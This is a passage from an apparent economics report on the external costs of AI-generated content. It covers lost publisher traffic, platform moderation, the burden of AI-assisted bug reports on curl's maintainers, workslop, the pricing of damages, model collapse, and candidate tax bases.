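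The websites' problem resembles the difficulty Coase saw in bargaining between many parties. The CMA gave websites a clearer right to refuse the use of their content in AI answers, but that right has little value to a site that Google can replace. Websites would do better by bargaining together, though an agreement among competitors to withhold their content could break competition law. A publisher with exclusive reporting is in a stronger position and may be able to get paid just by threatening to leave.

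The CMA requires Google to let websites opt out individual pages by March 2027. A newspaper might then keep its investigations out of AI Overviews while leaving its weather page in. The European Commission has been investigating since December 2025 whether Google used publishers' content without letting them refuse. An opt-out like the British one would give European publishers an option that most websites have so far declined. In the United States, a court dismissed suits by the publisher Penske Media and the education company Chegg in 2026, and both have appealed.

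### Paying for licences, crawls or citations

Licensing pays publishers even when readers don't visit their sites. In 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's agreement with the newspaper's owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. According to trade press reports from September 2026 that Liu cites, Google has also invited roughly 100 publishers into a programme that pays them if an AI answer draws on their work. Google has not published the list of these publishers, which are a tiny fraction of the sites it summarises.

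The form of payment affects what publishers produce. A fixed annual fee can keep a newsroom open, but it gives the publisher no extra incentive to report one more story unless the publisher expects better terms at renewal. A payment each time a story helps answer a question rewards new reporting more directly, but it favors subjects that people search for often. A council budget may not be one of them, even if it affects thousands of residents, because few take an interest until something goes wrong.

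Agarwal and Sen warn that licence fees don't replace the chance to turn a visitor into a subscriber, and could make publishers dependent on Google. Large publishers can negotiate, while small ones may have to accept Google's terms or may get no offer at all. This is one reason some people prefer to fund journalism through a tax.

In July 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, announced a test of payment per crawl, which did not require each publisher to negotiate. A website set a price for each request, and an AI crawler that had not agreed to pay received a message with the price instead of the page. PPC Land reports that about a year later Cloudflare dropped this approach, chose to pay publishers per citation instead, and gave the collapse in traffic as its reason.

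A charge per crawl suits server costs, which rise with each request, but it suits lost readership poorly because a company can download a page once and use it in any number of answers. If one download led to overviews that replaced 1,000 visits worth 3 cents each, the publisher would need to charge $30 to recover its revenue. If the page never appeared in an answer, the same charge would far exceed any harm. Google was also hard to charge because it uses the same crawler for ordinary search and AI Overviews, so a publisher that blocked the crawler would lose its place in the search results.

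Payment per citation follows the use of content more closely, but the money may not go to the sites that lost readers. Xu and colleagues found that almost 30 percent of the websites cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. Those sites would probably have received few visits from that search anyway. An overview also takes clicks from top-ranked pages that it doesn't cite, and those pages would receive no payment.

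## Who pays for sorting and removing the material?

The time people spend sorting AI-generated material is lost to everyone, whereas the revenue a publisher loses goes to someone else. Large platforms report handling the most material, but software does much of their sorting. Volunteers and small non-profits handle far less material and often have to judge each item by hand. Individual recipients do their own checking, and hardly anyone records how long it takes.

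### What the platforms counted

The New York Times collected several companies' figures in August 2026, according to 金融界's *一边造AI一边清垃圾，硅谷开始为失控内容买单* (2026), an account on a Chinese financial news site. These figures, with later ones from Deezer, measure different things:

| Company | What it counted | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | "Spammy" tracks removed, whether or not AI made them | 12 months to September 2025 | Over 75 million |
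| YouTube (not confirmed by Google) | Channels removed for coordinated synthetic spam | Six months | 130,000 |
| TikTok | Videos removed for breaking its AI rules | January to March 2026 | Over 377,000 |
| Deezer | Fully AI-generated tracks among new uploads | June 2026 | About 90,000 a day, over 50% at the peak |
| Apple Music | Fully AI-generated tracks among monthly uploads | Reported in April 2026 | More than a third |

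Spotify's total of more than 75 million removed tracks covers spam of all kinds, including mass uploads, duplicates and artificially short tracks, and Spotify gives no figure for how many of them AI produced. Some headlines still called them AI tracks, including eWeek's *Spotify Removes 75M AI Spam Tracks in Major Crackdown* (2025). The removals average about 205,000 a day, but a Spotify executive put new uploads at around 100,000 a day, according to Bandwagon's *Spotify removes over 75 million AI-generated spam tracks*. Spotify probably removed many tracks from earlier years, or left the ones it blocked on arrival out of the upload figure.

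The figure of 130,000 channels comes from *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, a paper by Google researchers (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026). Their software looks for groups of related accounts that post synthetic spam, and it led a "major Online Video Platform" to shut down 50,000 such groups. The Times took the platform to be YouTube, which Google has not confirmed, according to Outlook Respawn. Because the software looks for coordination, the count would miss a creator working alone on one low-quality channel.

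The music services' percentages measure how much AI music was uploaded, not how much was removed. TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal wave of AI-created uploads* (2026) reports that Deezer, a French streaming service, put the AI share of new tracks at 44 percent in April 2026, or almost 75,000 a day. By June the share had passed half on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The Apple Music figure refers to monthly uploads and comes from an AppleInsider report of an interview with its vice president Oliver Schusser, according to StreamingMeme's *Apple Music says over a third of uploads are AI-generated* (2026). Both companies use their own detection software.

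Deezer's totals are hard to reconcile with its daily rate. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer detected more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. It tagged 13.4 million of them in 2025, which leaves almost 29 million for the first eight months of 2026, or about 118,000 a day. This is well above the 90,000 a day it reported for June. The larger total may include older tracks that Deezer scanned later.

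AI-generated tracks account for less than 0.5 percent of listening on Apple Music and 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer. In 2025, Deezer judged up to 85 percent of those streams fraudulent, meaning that someone had inflated the play counts, and it paid no royalties on them. The number of uploads is therefore a poor measure of how much time listeners lose.

### What removal costs a platform

None of these announcements gives a cost. Spotify says it has "invested massively" in fighting spam but doesn't say how much. In 2019, YouTube wrote that Google had more than 10,000 people detecting, reviewing and removing content, but the figure covers every kind of violation and predates current AI generators. TikTok told American senators in January 2024 that it expected to spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety that year, a budget that also pays for child protection and much else.

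People probably spend little time on each item. In the system that Liu and colleagues describe, a language model halved the number of human reviews and saved about 83 hours. If the remaining reviews took just as long, people still spent another 83 hours on them. That is about two seconds for each of the 130,000 channels if the figure covers all six months, or one minute if the platform saved 83 hours every week. These estimates don't include the cost of engineers and computing.

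AI has made moderation cheaper partly because bulk producers leave patterns that software can find. Deezer's detector looks for faint traces that music generators leave in the sound. Deezer estimates that the detector misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. At 90,000 human tracks a day, that would mean fewer than nine false alarms. Deezer sells the detector to other companies, which helps pay for the clean-up but also gives Deezer a reason to present it favourably.

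Software helps less when content is poor but breaks no rule. Weedon and colleagues note that moderators can struggle to justify removing such material. They also say that platforms had already cut their trust and safety staff, so a platform may save money by leaving the sorting to its users.

Platforms have some control over these costs. Uploaders don't pay for moderation, but platforms chose to accept uploads on those terms, earn money from the traffic, and can change the terms. Deezer, for example, now removes AI tracks that nobody has streamed for six months, as well as those used for fraud. Google and Meta also make generators, so part of what they spend on moderation is a cost of their own products.

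Mistakes in sorting and removal harm honest creators. Software that removes accounts in groups could remove those of someone who legitimately runs several channels. When the newsletter platform Substack introduced an AI detector, some writers complained that it had flagged their own prose and left them to prove they wrote it, according to 金融界. A platform's moderation budget would not include the time writers spend proving authorship.

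### From bug reports to hours to money

Free software projects have much smaller teams. curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, runs in phones, cars and televisions and has perhaps 30 billion installations. Seven people handled its security reports in 2025, most of them in their spare time. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published detailed figures on those reports.

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, a programme that pays people who report real vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit. The number and quality of reports then changed twice:

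| Period | Reports | Real vulnerabilities | Other real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | About 7 a month | 15% | 19% |
| First half of 2025 | About 9 a month | 5% | – |
| Spring 2026 | More than 30 a month | 15–16% | About 43% |

In the first half of 2025, the number of reports was only slightly above the earlier average, but their value had fallen by two thirds. Stenberg classed about 20 percent of submissions as AI slop and suspected that AI had misled the people who sent others. Bad reports were already common, but the team could usually dismiss them within minutes. A long, plausible report of a flaw that doesn't exist takes much more work, because someone has to confirm that the code is sound.

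Stenberg estimated in mid-2025 that each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes, and sometimes for as long as three hours. If the average was one hour each for 3.5 people, two reports a week took seven hours. At $75 an hour, an assumed rate for an experienced programmer, this comes to $525 a week, or about $27,000 a year. Stenberg's lowest and highest figures give annual costs of about $12,000 and $94,000.

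Only about $5,500 a year, a fifth of the middle estimate, is for reports that Stenberg recognised as AI slop. One report in 20 was valid, so the team spent about 70 hours, worth $5,250, for each real vulnerability. The average reward for finding one had been about $1,220.

The team charged nobody for these hours, and the harm from the reports can't be fully measured in money. Some of Stenberg's colleagues had perhaps three hours a week for curl, so a single false report could take up all of that time. He also said the reports seriously affected the team's morale.

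curl ended the bounty on January 31, 2026, after it had paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The false reports nearly disappeared by spring. Ending the payments may have discouraged people from submitting whatever a chatbot produced, but AI tools were also getting better at finding real flaws, and curl briefly changed the website through which it accepted reports. The figures can't separate these causes.

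curl was also unusually exposed. HackerOne, the company that hosted its bounty, compared it with similar programmes and found that reports to Ruby, Node and Rails had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Multiplying curl's costs by the number of free software projects would therefore exaggerate the total.

### When the reports are right

The work did not decrease when the slop ended. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), curl was receiving reports in May 2026 at four to five times the 2024 rate. Almost all of the reporters had used AI, and most of their reports were good.

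Again assuming 3.5 hours per report, seven reports a week take about 25 hours, which costs $96,000 a year. Total time more than triples, but the time per real vulnerability falls from 70 hours to 23 because a larger share of reports is valid. This estimate is probably too low, because a valid report also requires a fix, an investigation into when the flaw first appeared, and a public notice. Stenberg, who usually works 50 hours a week, was spending almost all his days on these reports.

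Stenberg can't solve the problem by ignoring reports written with AI. He says that leaving real flaws unfixed because a machine found them would make curl's users less safe. In September 2026, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic used the company's scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. Under rare conditions, the flaw could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer.

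Most AI findings are less important, and the tools are bad at judging which ones matter. Deciding what to do about possible flaws has not become much easier, even though finding them has. Stenberg says that in one batch of 45 supposed vulnerabilities, five were real, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all and one was completely wrong. One security engineer's week of AI-assisted work gave the curl team 22 issues to assess, and only one had become a confirmed vulnerability when Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* described the results.

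The curl team also benefits from AI. AI scanners led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in less than a year, and AI reviewers catch some mistakes in proposed code that people miss. Proposed code never caused as much trouble as security reports, because about 200 automated checks run on each proposal before a person needs to look at it. Contributors whose code fails these checks have to fix it without taking up the team's time. Security reports can't be filtered the same way, because no automated test can yet establish whether an odd behaviour is dangerous.

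In October 2026 curl began requiring people who find a security flaw of low or medium severity to report it publicly, so that outsiders can help assess and fix it. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. The overload has thus shifted some risk from the maintainers to everyone who uses the program.

People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported a similar increase when Stenberg asked maintainers on social media (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). The poll was informal, and projects without the problem had less reason to answer.

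Accurate reports take maintainers' time to check, but they also protect people who had no part in writing or receiving them. A charge equal to the value of that time could discourage a report that would prevent far greater damage. The companies that build curl into their products also benefit from the maintainers' work, and Stenberg wants more of them to help pay for it.

### Magazines, Wikipedia and arXiv

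Other gatekeepers have fewer figures on the time they lose, but they have changed their rules in response to AI-generated material. Neil Clarke told NPR that *Clarkesworld* had received 700 genuine stories and 500 machine-written ones in February 2023 by the time he closed submissions on the 20th. Rejecting the machine-written stories would take about 17 hours at an assumed two minutes each.

In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia adopted a faster way to delete machine-written articles that nobody had checked. An administrator can now delete such an article without the usual week of discussion if it contains clear evidence, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or references to works that don't exist. This saves volunteers time on the obvious cases, but someone still has to read the sources when an article has real references and subtly wrong claims.

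arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, has volunteer moderators who screen submissions. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. The section explained that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and that language models had made them easy to produce.

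arXiv's rule moves much of the sorting to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are often unpaid as well. It also delays a careful survey by a human author. A count of hours saved at arXiv would miss both costs, while adding the hours of every gatekeeper could count the same paper twice if its author submits it to one journal after another.

### What workers lose to "workslop"

An employee who receives poor AI-written reports can't stop them from coming. In *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (2025), Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues used "workslop" to mean AI-made work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Of the 1,150 full-time US desk workers they surveyed, 40 percent said they had received workslop in the previous month. Respondents estimated that they spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance.

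Niederhoffer and colleagues used these answers and respondents' salaries to calculate a cost of $186 a month for each affected worker. For a company of 10,000 people, 41 percent of whom are affected, this comes to just over $9 million a year. If the workers earn $48 an hour, $186 equals just under four hours' pay, or a little more than 2 percent of a working month. Averaged over all employees, the loss is about 1 percent of working time.

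The survey came from Stanford University's Social Media Lab and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers and benefits if managers think their staff need help using AI. Stanford's involvement gives the work some independence, but people had to remember how long they spent on documents that annoyed them and guess whether AI had written them. A bad memo may also have taken two hours to sort out before AI existed, so the whole two hours can't be attributed to AI.

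The estimate leaves out any time the sender saved. Suppose AI saves one employee three hours on a report, but a colleague spends two extra hours checking it. The company gains an hour, though the colleague can reasonably object. If AI saves the sender only one hour, the company loses an hour. A survey that covers only the recipient's time can't show whether the company gained or lost time overall. The company also bears most of this cost itself, so most of the $9 million would not be an external cost even if the figure were accurate.

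Public offices can't ban AI-written documents as easily as an employer can. *AI 'productivity pollution'* (Elgan, 2026) cites an Economist podcast's report that AI-written benefit applications, planning objections and parking appeals are overwhelming British officials. It also cites an MIT study of American federal courts, which found AI-generated text in about 18 percent of civil complaints, up from almost none in 2023. Such complaints may take longer to check if they cite nonexistent cases, but the percentage doesn't measure how much time judges lose.

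Many of these documents may be useful to the people who send them. Someone who never understood a benefits form may now receive money she was legally entitled to. The time officials spend on valid claims is part of providing the benefit, and the old paperwork may have kept costs down because some people who deserved help couldn't complete it.

A valid appeal can still delay other people's. If an office can process 100 appeals a week and AI raises the number it receives from 90 to 120, the queue grows by 20 a week even if every appeal is justified. People who write their own appeals wait just as long as those who use AI. The office could hire more staff or use AI to sort the appeals, but anyone whose appeal the AI wrongly rejects has to spend more time challenging the decision.

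## Can the damage be given a price?

A Pigouvian tax has to match marginal damage, the harm from one more item. A regulator could not set the tax just by adding up the hours that programmers, editors and officials lose, because dividing that total by the number of items gives the average damage, which can be far from the marginal damage.

Suppose two publishers put out a million junk pages a day between them. The first makes 990,000 crude pages, and a search engine's filter catches all of them. The second makes 10,000 pages designed to get past the filter. Most of these go unread, but 100 reach the top of the search results, and each wastes ten seconds for each of 1,000 people. If people's time is worth $18 an hour, each of those 100 pages does $50 of damage, for a total of $5,000 a day. The filter costs another $1,000 a day to run, however many pages it checks. The total damage is therefore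 $6,000 a day, or an average of 0.6 cents a page.

A tax of 0.6 cents a page would collect $5,940 from the first publisher and $60 from the second, even though the second causes all of the readers' losses. The second publisher can't know which 100 pages will succeed, so the right charge is the expected damage of 50 cents a page, more than 80 times the 0.6-cent average. Removing one crude page would save nothing, although the search engine could switch off its filter if they all disappeared.

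Real markets are lopsided too. On Deezer, AI-generated tracks are a large share of uploads but a tiny share of streams. Damage per item can also change with volume. One more appeal to a public office delays nobody while staff have time to spare, but lengthens everyone's wait once there is a queue.

A regulator would also have to subtract benefits. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) argues that people want far more specialised content than anyone could afford to make by hand, and that slop meets some of this demand. When people pay for a product, its price reflects at least part of what they get from it. Viewers pay nothing for an ad-funded page, so the publisher's revenue may not reflect their enjoyment. In the first section's example, a page did $5 of damage to 100 visitors and left 900 others unharmed. If those 900 each got a cent's worth of amusement, the total benefit of $9 would exceed the damage.

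### What email spam cost in 2012

Economists have already tried to price the harm from one kind of unwanted content, spam. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, so the harm was roughly 100 times the revenue. The working-paper version (Reiley and Rao, 2012) puts spam's ratio of harm to gain at three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of car pollution.

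In Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), the economist Joshua Gans explained how the total was calculated. The larger part, $14 billion, is the value of the time people spent on spam that got past their filters, at five seconds a message and $25 an hour. The rest is a rough figure of $6.5 billion for technology, about the annual revenue of the security company Symantec.

Five seconds at $25 an hour is worth 3.5 cents, so $14 billion a year in lost time implies that about 1.1 billion spam messages reach people's inboxes each day. Rao and Reiley wrote that users would receive 100 times as much spam if firms did not invest in stopping it. Averaged over all that spam, including the blocked messages, the lost time is worth about 0.035 cents a message, a hundredth of the cost of one that reaches an inbox. A tax based on the lower figure would barely affect a spammer who had learned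 to get past the filters.

The five seconds are also uncertain. Gans asked other people and thought one second was more realistic, which reduces the cost of users' time to $2.8 billion and the total to $9.3 billion. He also put the spammers' gain at $300 million. With both changes, society still lost about $31 for every dollar the spammers gained. The estimate is therefore precise enough to show that spam does far more harm than good, but not to set a tax per message, because the cost of each message that arrives could be 3.5 cents or 0.7 cents.

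It is unclear whether the $20 billion total covers American or worldwide costs. The abstract refers to American costs, but a passage quoted by the New Statesman gives the figure as a worldwide total. If it covers only the United States, comparing it with worldwide revenue understates the ratio of costs to revenue.

Gans objected on more basic grounds that the cost of fighting spam is part of the cost of letting strangers write to one another, and he suggested that some people might be better off with a closed system. Anyone who takes unsolicited work faces the same choice. *Clarkesworld* could avoid most machine-written stories by reading only authors its editors know, but it would miss new writers, and a count of the editors' hours would not include that loss.

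The security company Kaspersky put spam at 72 percent of email in 2012 and 47 percent in 2024. Google said in 2023 that Gmail blocked more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. If other providers matched that rate, about one spam message in 1,000 would get through, compared with one in 100 in Rao and Reiley's calculation. Barracuda, a security company that worked with university researchers, judged 51 percent of the spam it detected in April 2025 to be AI-generated. A well-written message may take longer than five seconds to recognise, so damage per delivered message could rise even as the number of delivered messages falls.

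### Spending on protection and lost time

When a town's water is contaminated, economists can add up what residents spend on bottled water. The total is usually a minimum estimate of the damage, because some people put up with the bad water or fall ill despite their precautions. For AI-generated content, the equivalent is spending on detectors, filters and moderators, but platforms don't publish what they spend on AI-generated material alone. Their budgets also wouldn't include what people lose when an organization closes a program to protect itself, as curl did with its bug bounty.

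People may also pay for protection that doesn't work. In Fu and Hanaki's *Paying AI to Detect AI* (2025), participants tried to tell whether AI had written news articles. They would pay more for help from an AI detector than from other people, although the detector was no more useful. Human help was better for articles by GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models tested. Participants also would not pay more when the task got harder. Their spending depended on how well they expected the detector to work, so sales of such tools would be a poor measure of harm.

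Lost time is easier to connect to a single item, at least where people handle each one by hand. With the hours and wage assumed earlier for curl, one more security report costs the team about $260. This is close to marginal damage because each report adds to the total hours, but it leaves out the benefit of valid reports.

Nobody outside the social media platforms knows how many seconds people spend on an unwanted item. The platforms know how long each item stays on screen, but someone who watches for 20 seconds may be enjoying it. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand AI slop, notes that recommendation algorithms treat likes and shares as evidence of interest, even though some may come from bots. A regulator who relied on the same data could mistake a nuisance for a popular product, or the reverse.

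The value of an hour is also open to dispute. Rao and Reiley used an average wage, but people read much of their email, and nearly all of their social media, in their free time. The US Department of Transportation values time on local personal trips at half of hourly household income. A similar discount would halve the $14 billion.

### What people would pay to avoid AI

Economists can also ask people what they would pay, or observe what they choose when their own money is at stake. The two methods can produce very different estimates.

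Chorus.fm's *Survey Says Users Want AI-Music Disclosure* quotes Reuters on a survey for Deezer, in which 45 percent of respondents wanted a way to filter AI music and 40 percent said they would skip it entirely. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and their answers don't give a price for the damage.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people act on such opinions. In December 2024, they had 654 Americans read the first part of a short story written by GPT-4 in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Half learned that an AI had written it, while the other half believed Brown had. Everyone then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending. A randomly drawn price determined whether they could read it, so nobody could gain by understating the amount.

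Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, but their offers for the ending differed from other readers' by only 0.2 cents, or about 1 percent. They were also willing to do about as much typing for it. Even the 37 percent who said they would pay more for human writing did not do so. This experiment can't show whether a label would stop people from starting a story, because its readers made their offers after reading half of the story.

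Music listeners did respond to disclosure. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *When Music is Made by AI*, played human-made and AI-generated songs to 1,248 German-speaking fans of pop and electronic dance music. Listeners who were not told which songs were AI-generated slightly preferred those songs and would pay the same for both kinds. Disclosure lowered both enjoyment and the amount listeners would pay. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that disclosure mainly affected pop listeners and that an earlier experiment with dance music found no drop in ratings. Both experiments date from 2024, when music generators were weaker and listeners had less experience of them.

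A drop in price after disclosure measures how much people care about a song's origin, but not the harm the song does to anyone else or the time a listener loses skipping 20 others to find one she likes. If a service hides the origin, its customers may pay for songs they would have refused had they known, which is closer to deception than to pollution.

Honest publishers may lose readers when people wrongly suspect them of using AI-generated images. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI-generated one. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter was similar for both images. But demand was about 10 percentage points lower among people who believed the image was AI-generated, even when they had seen the real photograph. Suspicion may not explain all of this gap,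 because people formed these beliefs themselves, and those who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect it.

Auctions registered for June and July 2026 in *Valuing AI Art* (Heinrich, 2026) may provide more evidence on prices. Bidders compete for artworks and mugs with poems on them, and only some bidders learn whether a person or an AI made the item.

These experiments all concern single works or a single outlet, but a person's main complaint may be about a whole feed. Suppose a user would pay $1 a month for a perfect filter that removed 500 AI-generated items a month. The average damage to that user would be 0.2 cents per item. If the platform offered the filter for free, most of that damage would disappear without a tax. Pinterest has begun to offer its own, imperfect filter for free. The share of users who switch on such a filter would also be useful evidence of the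 damage, because doing so takes some effort.

### Taking the content away

The most direct test would be to remove AI-generated content from some people's feeds and compare those people with others whose feeds stay the same. Agarwal and Sen did this for AI Overviews, but they measured clicks and satisfaction rather than what the summaries were worth to people.

A similar experiment on social media is practical. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Budak, Kamin and Rutherford (2026) built a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. It sent the text of the first 50 to 100 posts to a server, which rearranged them before the user saw them. Between July and September 2024, 17,095 people installed it, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week. The study tested ways to reduce political polarization, but a similar extension could hide posts that a detector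 flags as AI-generated.

Researchers could then price the damage by asking participants how much they would need to be paid to give up the filter. Hunt Allcott and colleagues used a version of this method in a 2020 study of Facebook. They offered people money to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and the median user wanted about $100. Some participants might instead pay to get AI-generated posts back, which would show that the benefits of the posts exceeded the nuisance for them.

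This experiment would still miss any harm that spreads beyond the individual feed. Participants would still live among people who see AI posts, and removing those posts from a few thousand feeds would not raise human creators' earnings. Researchers would have to clean the feeds of an entire country or language group to measure those effects. They would also need a better slop detector than now exists if they wanted to remove only the bad material.

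Loss of trust is one of the wider effects, and it is hard to express in money. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to show randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Trust in news, including trust in the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations, yet daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5 percent soon afterwards. An estimate of the damage based on visits alone would therefore show a gain, even though trust fell. Visits may have risen because readers valued a careful source more once they trusted news in general less.

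### The Information Pollution Index

Zhang and Zhang propose to combine several kinds of harm in one number instead of pricing each separately. Their Information Pollution Index is a weighted sum of four parts, each of which runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst):

index = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + w₃I₃ + w₄I₄

Nobody can observe these parts directly, so Zhang and Zhang suggest a stand-in for each:

| Part | What it means | Observable stand-in |
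|---|---|---|
| I₁, pollution density | Low-quality share of the content that reaches people | Low-quality share of impressions, the number of times items appear on screens |
| I₂, welfare loss | How far society falls short of the best possible outcome | Complaints per impression, weighted by how serious the harm is |
| I₃, loss of trust | How far trust has fallen from its maximum | Extra departures among users who saw more pollution |
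| I₄, technology risk | How far AI generators are ahead of detectors | Drop in detectors' accuracy on new AI models |

The stand-ins measure harm imperfectly. People who believe a false article don't complain about it, so the most successful deception would not show up in I₂. Users who distrust a platform may stay because their friends are there, so I₃ may understate the damage. I₄ measures risk rather than harm. If a detector's accuracy falls from 95 to 76 percent, I₄ rises from 0 to 0.2, whether or not anyone has used the new model to mislead people.

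The weights are harder to set. In theory, each weight is the amount of welfare lost when that part rises slightly, divided by the sum of those amounts for all four parts. To calculate the weight on trust, a regulator would have to know how much worse off people are when trust falls by one point, and compare that with the harm from a slightly higher share of slop. Campante and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure this. A regulator who could make that comparison for every part would already know most of what is needed to set a tax. Zhang and Zhang recommend combining theory, data and expert judgment, but experts would then be deciding for themselves how much trust is worth.

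For their simulation, Zhang and Zhang set the weights by hand at 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. They report a correlation of −0.839 between the index and welfare and take this as confirmation that the index is valid. But the simulation uses the same theory as the index, in which pollution harms readers and erodes trust. The second part of the index also rises by definition when welfare falls, so some of the correlation is built in. With six other sets of weights, the correlation was weaker every time, between 0.486 and 0.710 in size.

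Even in the simulation, the index would be a doubtful guide to policy. The technical intervention had the lowest index, 0.622, but the joint policy had the highest welfare, with an index of 0.636. All five interventions have index values within 0.032 of each other. When Zhang and Zhang added 20 percent noise to the measurements, the average error was 0.045, which is enough to change the order. A regulator could still use the stand-ins separately. For example, the low-quality share of impressions would show whether slop was reaching more people, though it would not measure the harm to them.

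### Harm to later AI models

The harm AI-generated text does to later models depends on what else developers train them on. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Shumailov and colleagues trained each model mainly on the output of the previous one. Performance declined much less when they kept 10 percent of the original data in every round.

Developers don't have to throw away old data, and this makes a large difference. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two cases in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), using linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data. E is the first model's error, and n is the number of generations:

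replacing the data: error = n × E

accumulating the data: error ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

If each model trains only on its predecessor's output, the error is ten times as large by the tenth generation, but if each new batch is added to all the earlier ones, the error never exceeds about 1.65 times the original. Each batch still adds some noise, but it makes up a shrinking share of the data. Similarly, small language models trained on children's stories got worse when synthetic text replaced the original text and stayed stable when both accumulated.

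As data accumulates, training on all of it takes ever more computing. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, presented in 2025, Joshua Kazdan and colleagues accumulated real and synthetic data but trained each new model on only a fixed amount of it. Performance got worse slowly instead of collapsing.

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result in *Strong Model Collapse*, also presented in 2025. In their regression models, even when only 1 percent of the training data was synthetic, adding more data could eventually stop improving performance. The two groups disagree partly because they use "collapse" in different senses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors keep growing over generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data still helps, which it may not do even if errors stop growing.

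Some synthetic text is useful for training models. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). When there was plenty of data, models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Models trained only on AI-written textbooks did worse on many subjects than models trained on ordinary text. Developers produce such material deliberately and choose what to rephrase, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of a fake news site. But they are enough to rule out charging for every synthetic page as if it damaged future models.

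The cost of keeping slop out of training data would be a better basis for a price. Developers already filter web pages for quality, and they pay publishers for reliable text. But neither expense is due to AI pollution alone, since companies filtered the web before 2022 and a licence also buys fresh news and protection from lawsuits. The damage from a single page is probably too small to detect among the trillions of tokens in a training set.

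### Which damages have a number

In the table, a harm counts as measured if researchers have a reliable estimate of its size in any unit. Only false bug reports and workslop have even a rough cost per item, and most of the cost of workslop stays inside the firm.

| Damage | Status | Evidence so far | What a price still requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits that websites lose to AI Overviews | Measured | A randomized experiment | The value of work that stops as a result |
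| Time spent on false bug reports | Partly measured | About $260 per report at curl, at an assumed wage | Records from other projects |
| Time spent on workslop | Partly measured | Nearly two hours per instance, as workers recall it | Time the senders saved, and the share of the cost borne outside the firm |
| Worse hiring when letters lose their meaning | Partly measured | A 1 percent loss in a simulation of one job site | Estimates for other kinds of work |
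| Platform moderation | Partly measured | Numbers of items removed | Spending on AI-generated items alone |
| Server load from AI crawlers | Partly measured | Growth in Wikimedia's bandwidth | Cost per request |
| Loss of trust in news | Partly measured | A fall of 0.1 standard deviations after a warning about AI images | The value of trust, and the effect of AI content itself |
| Human art that nobody makes | Partly measured | Fewer new works on two image sites | What the missing works were worth to viewers |
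| Harm to later AI models | Partly measured | Theory and laboratory training runs | The effect of slop that gets past developers' filters |
| Readers' time lost to junk pages and posts | Unmeasured | Counts of pages and views | Seconds lost per view, minus any enjoyment |
| Buyers' extra search time | Unmeasured | Sales and ratings, which don't record it | Time spent choosing, with and without AI works |
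| Good newcomers whom wary readers ignore | Unmeasured | None | Records that follow individual readers after a bad purchase |

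## Would a tax on output work?

Few of the harms from AI-generated content have a reliable price, so a government taxing the content would have to guess the rate. Even a badly set tax can do some good if it falls more heavily on harmful content than on the rest. Whether it does depends on the tax base, the thing the government measures and taxes. The main candidates are the tokens a model produces, the items people publish, platforms' advertising revenue, and the revenue or market value of AI companies.

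### Correcting harm and raising money

A corrective tax works when people change their behaviour to avoid it, as when a factory fits a filter to escape a smoke tax. A tax meant to raise money works best when people can't avoid it, because the government simply loses revenue if, for example, a company moves its sales abroad.

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), Faivre and Cen distinguish three aims for AI taxes: discouraging harm, paying for government oversight, and helping those who bear AI's costs. They count misinformation among AI's external costs because other people have to spend time checking cheaply made false content. But they say these costs are too diffuse to price easily, and the taxes they develop in most detail address lost payroll taxes and data centres' use of power and water.

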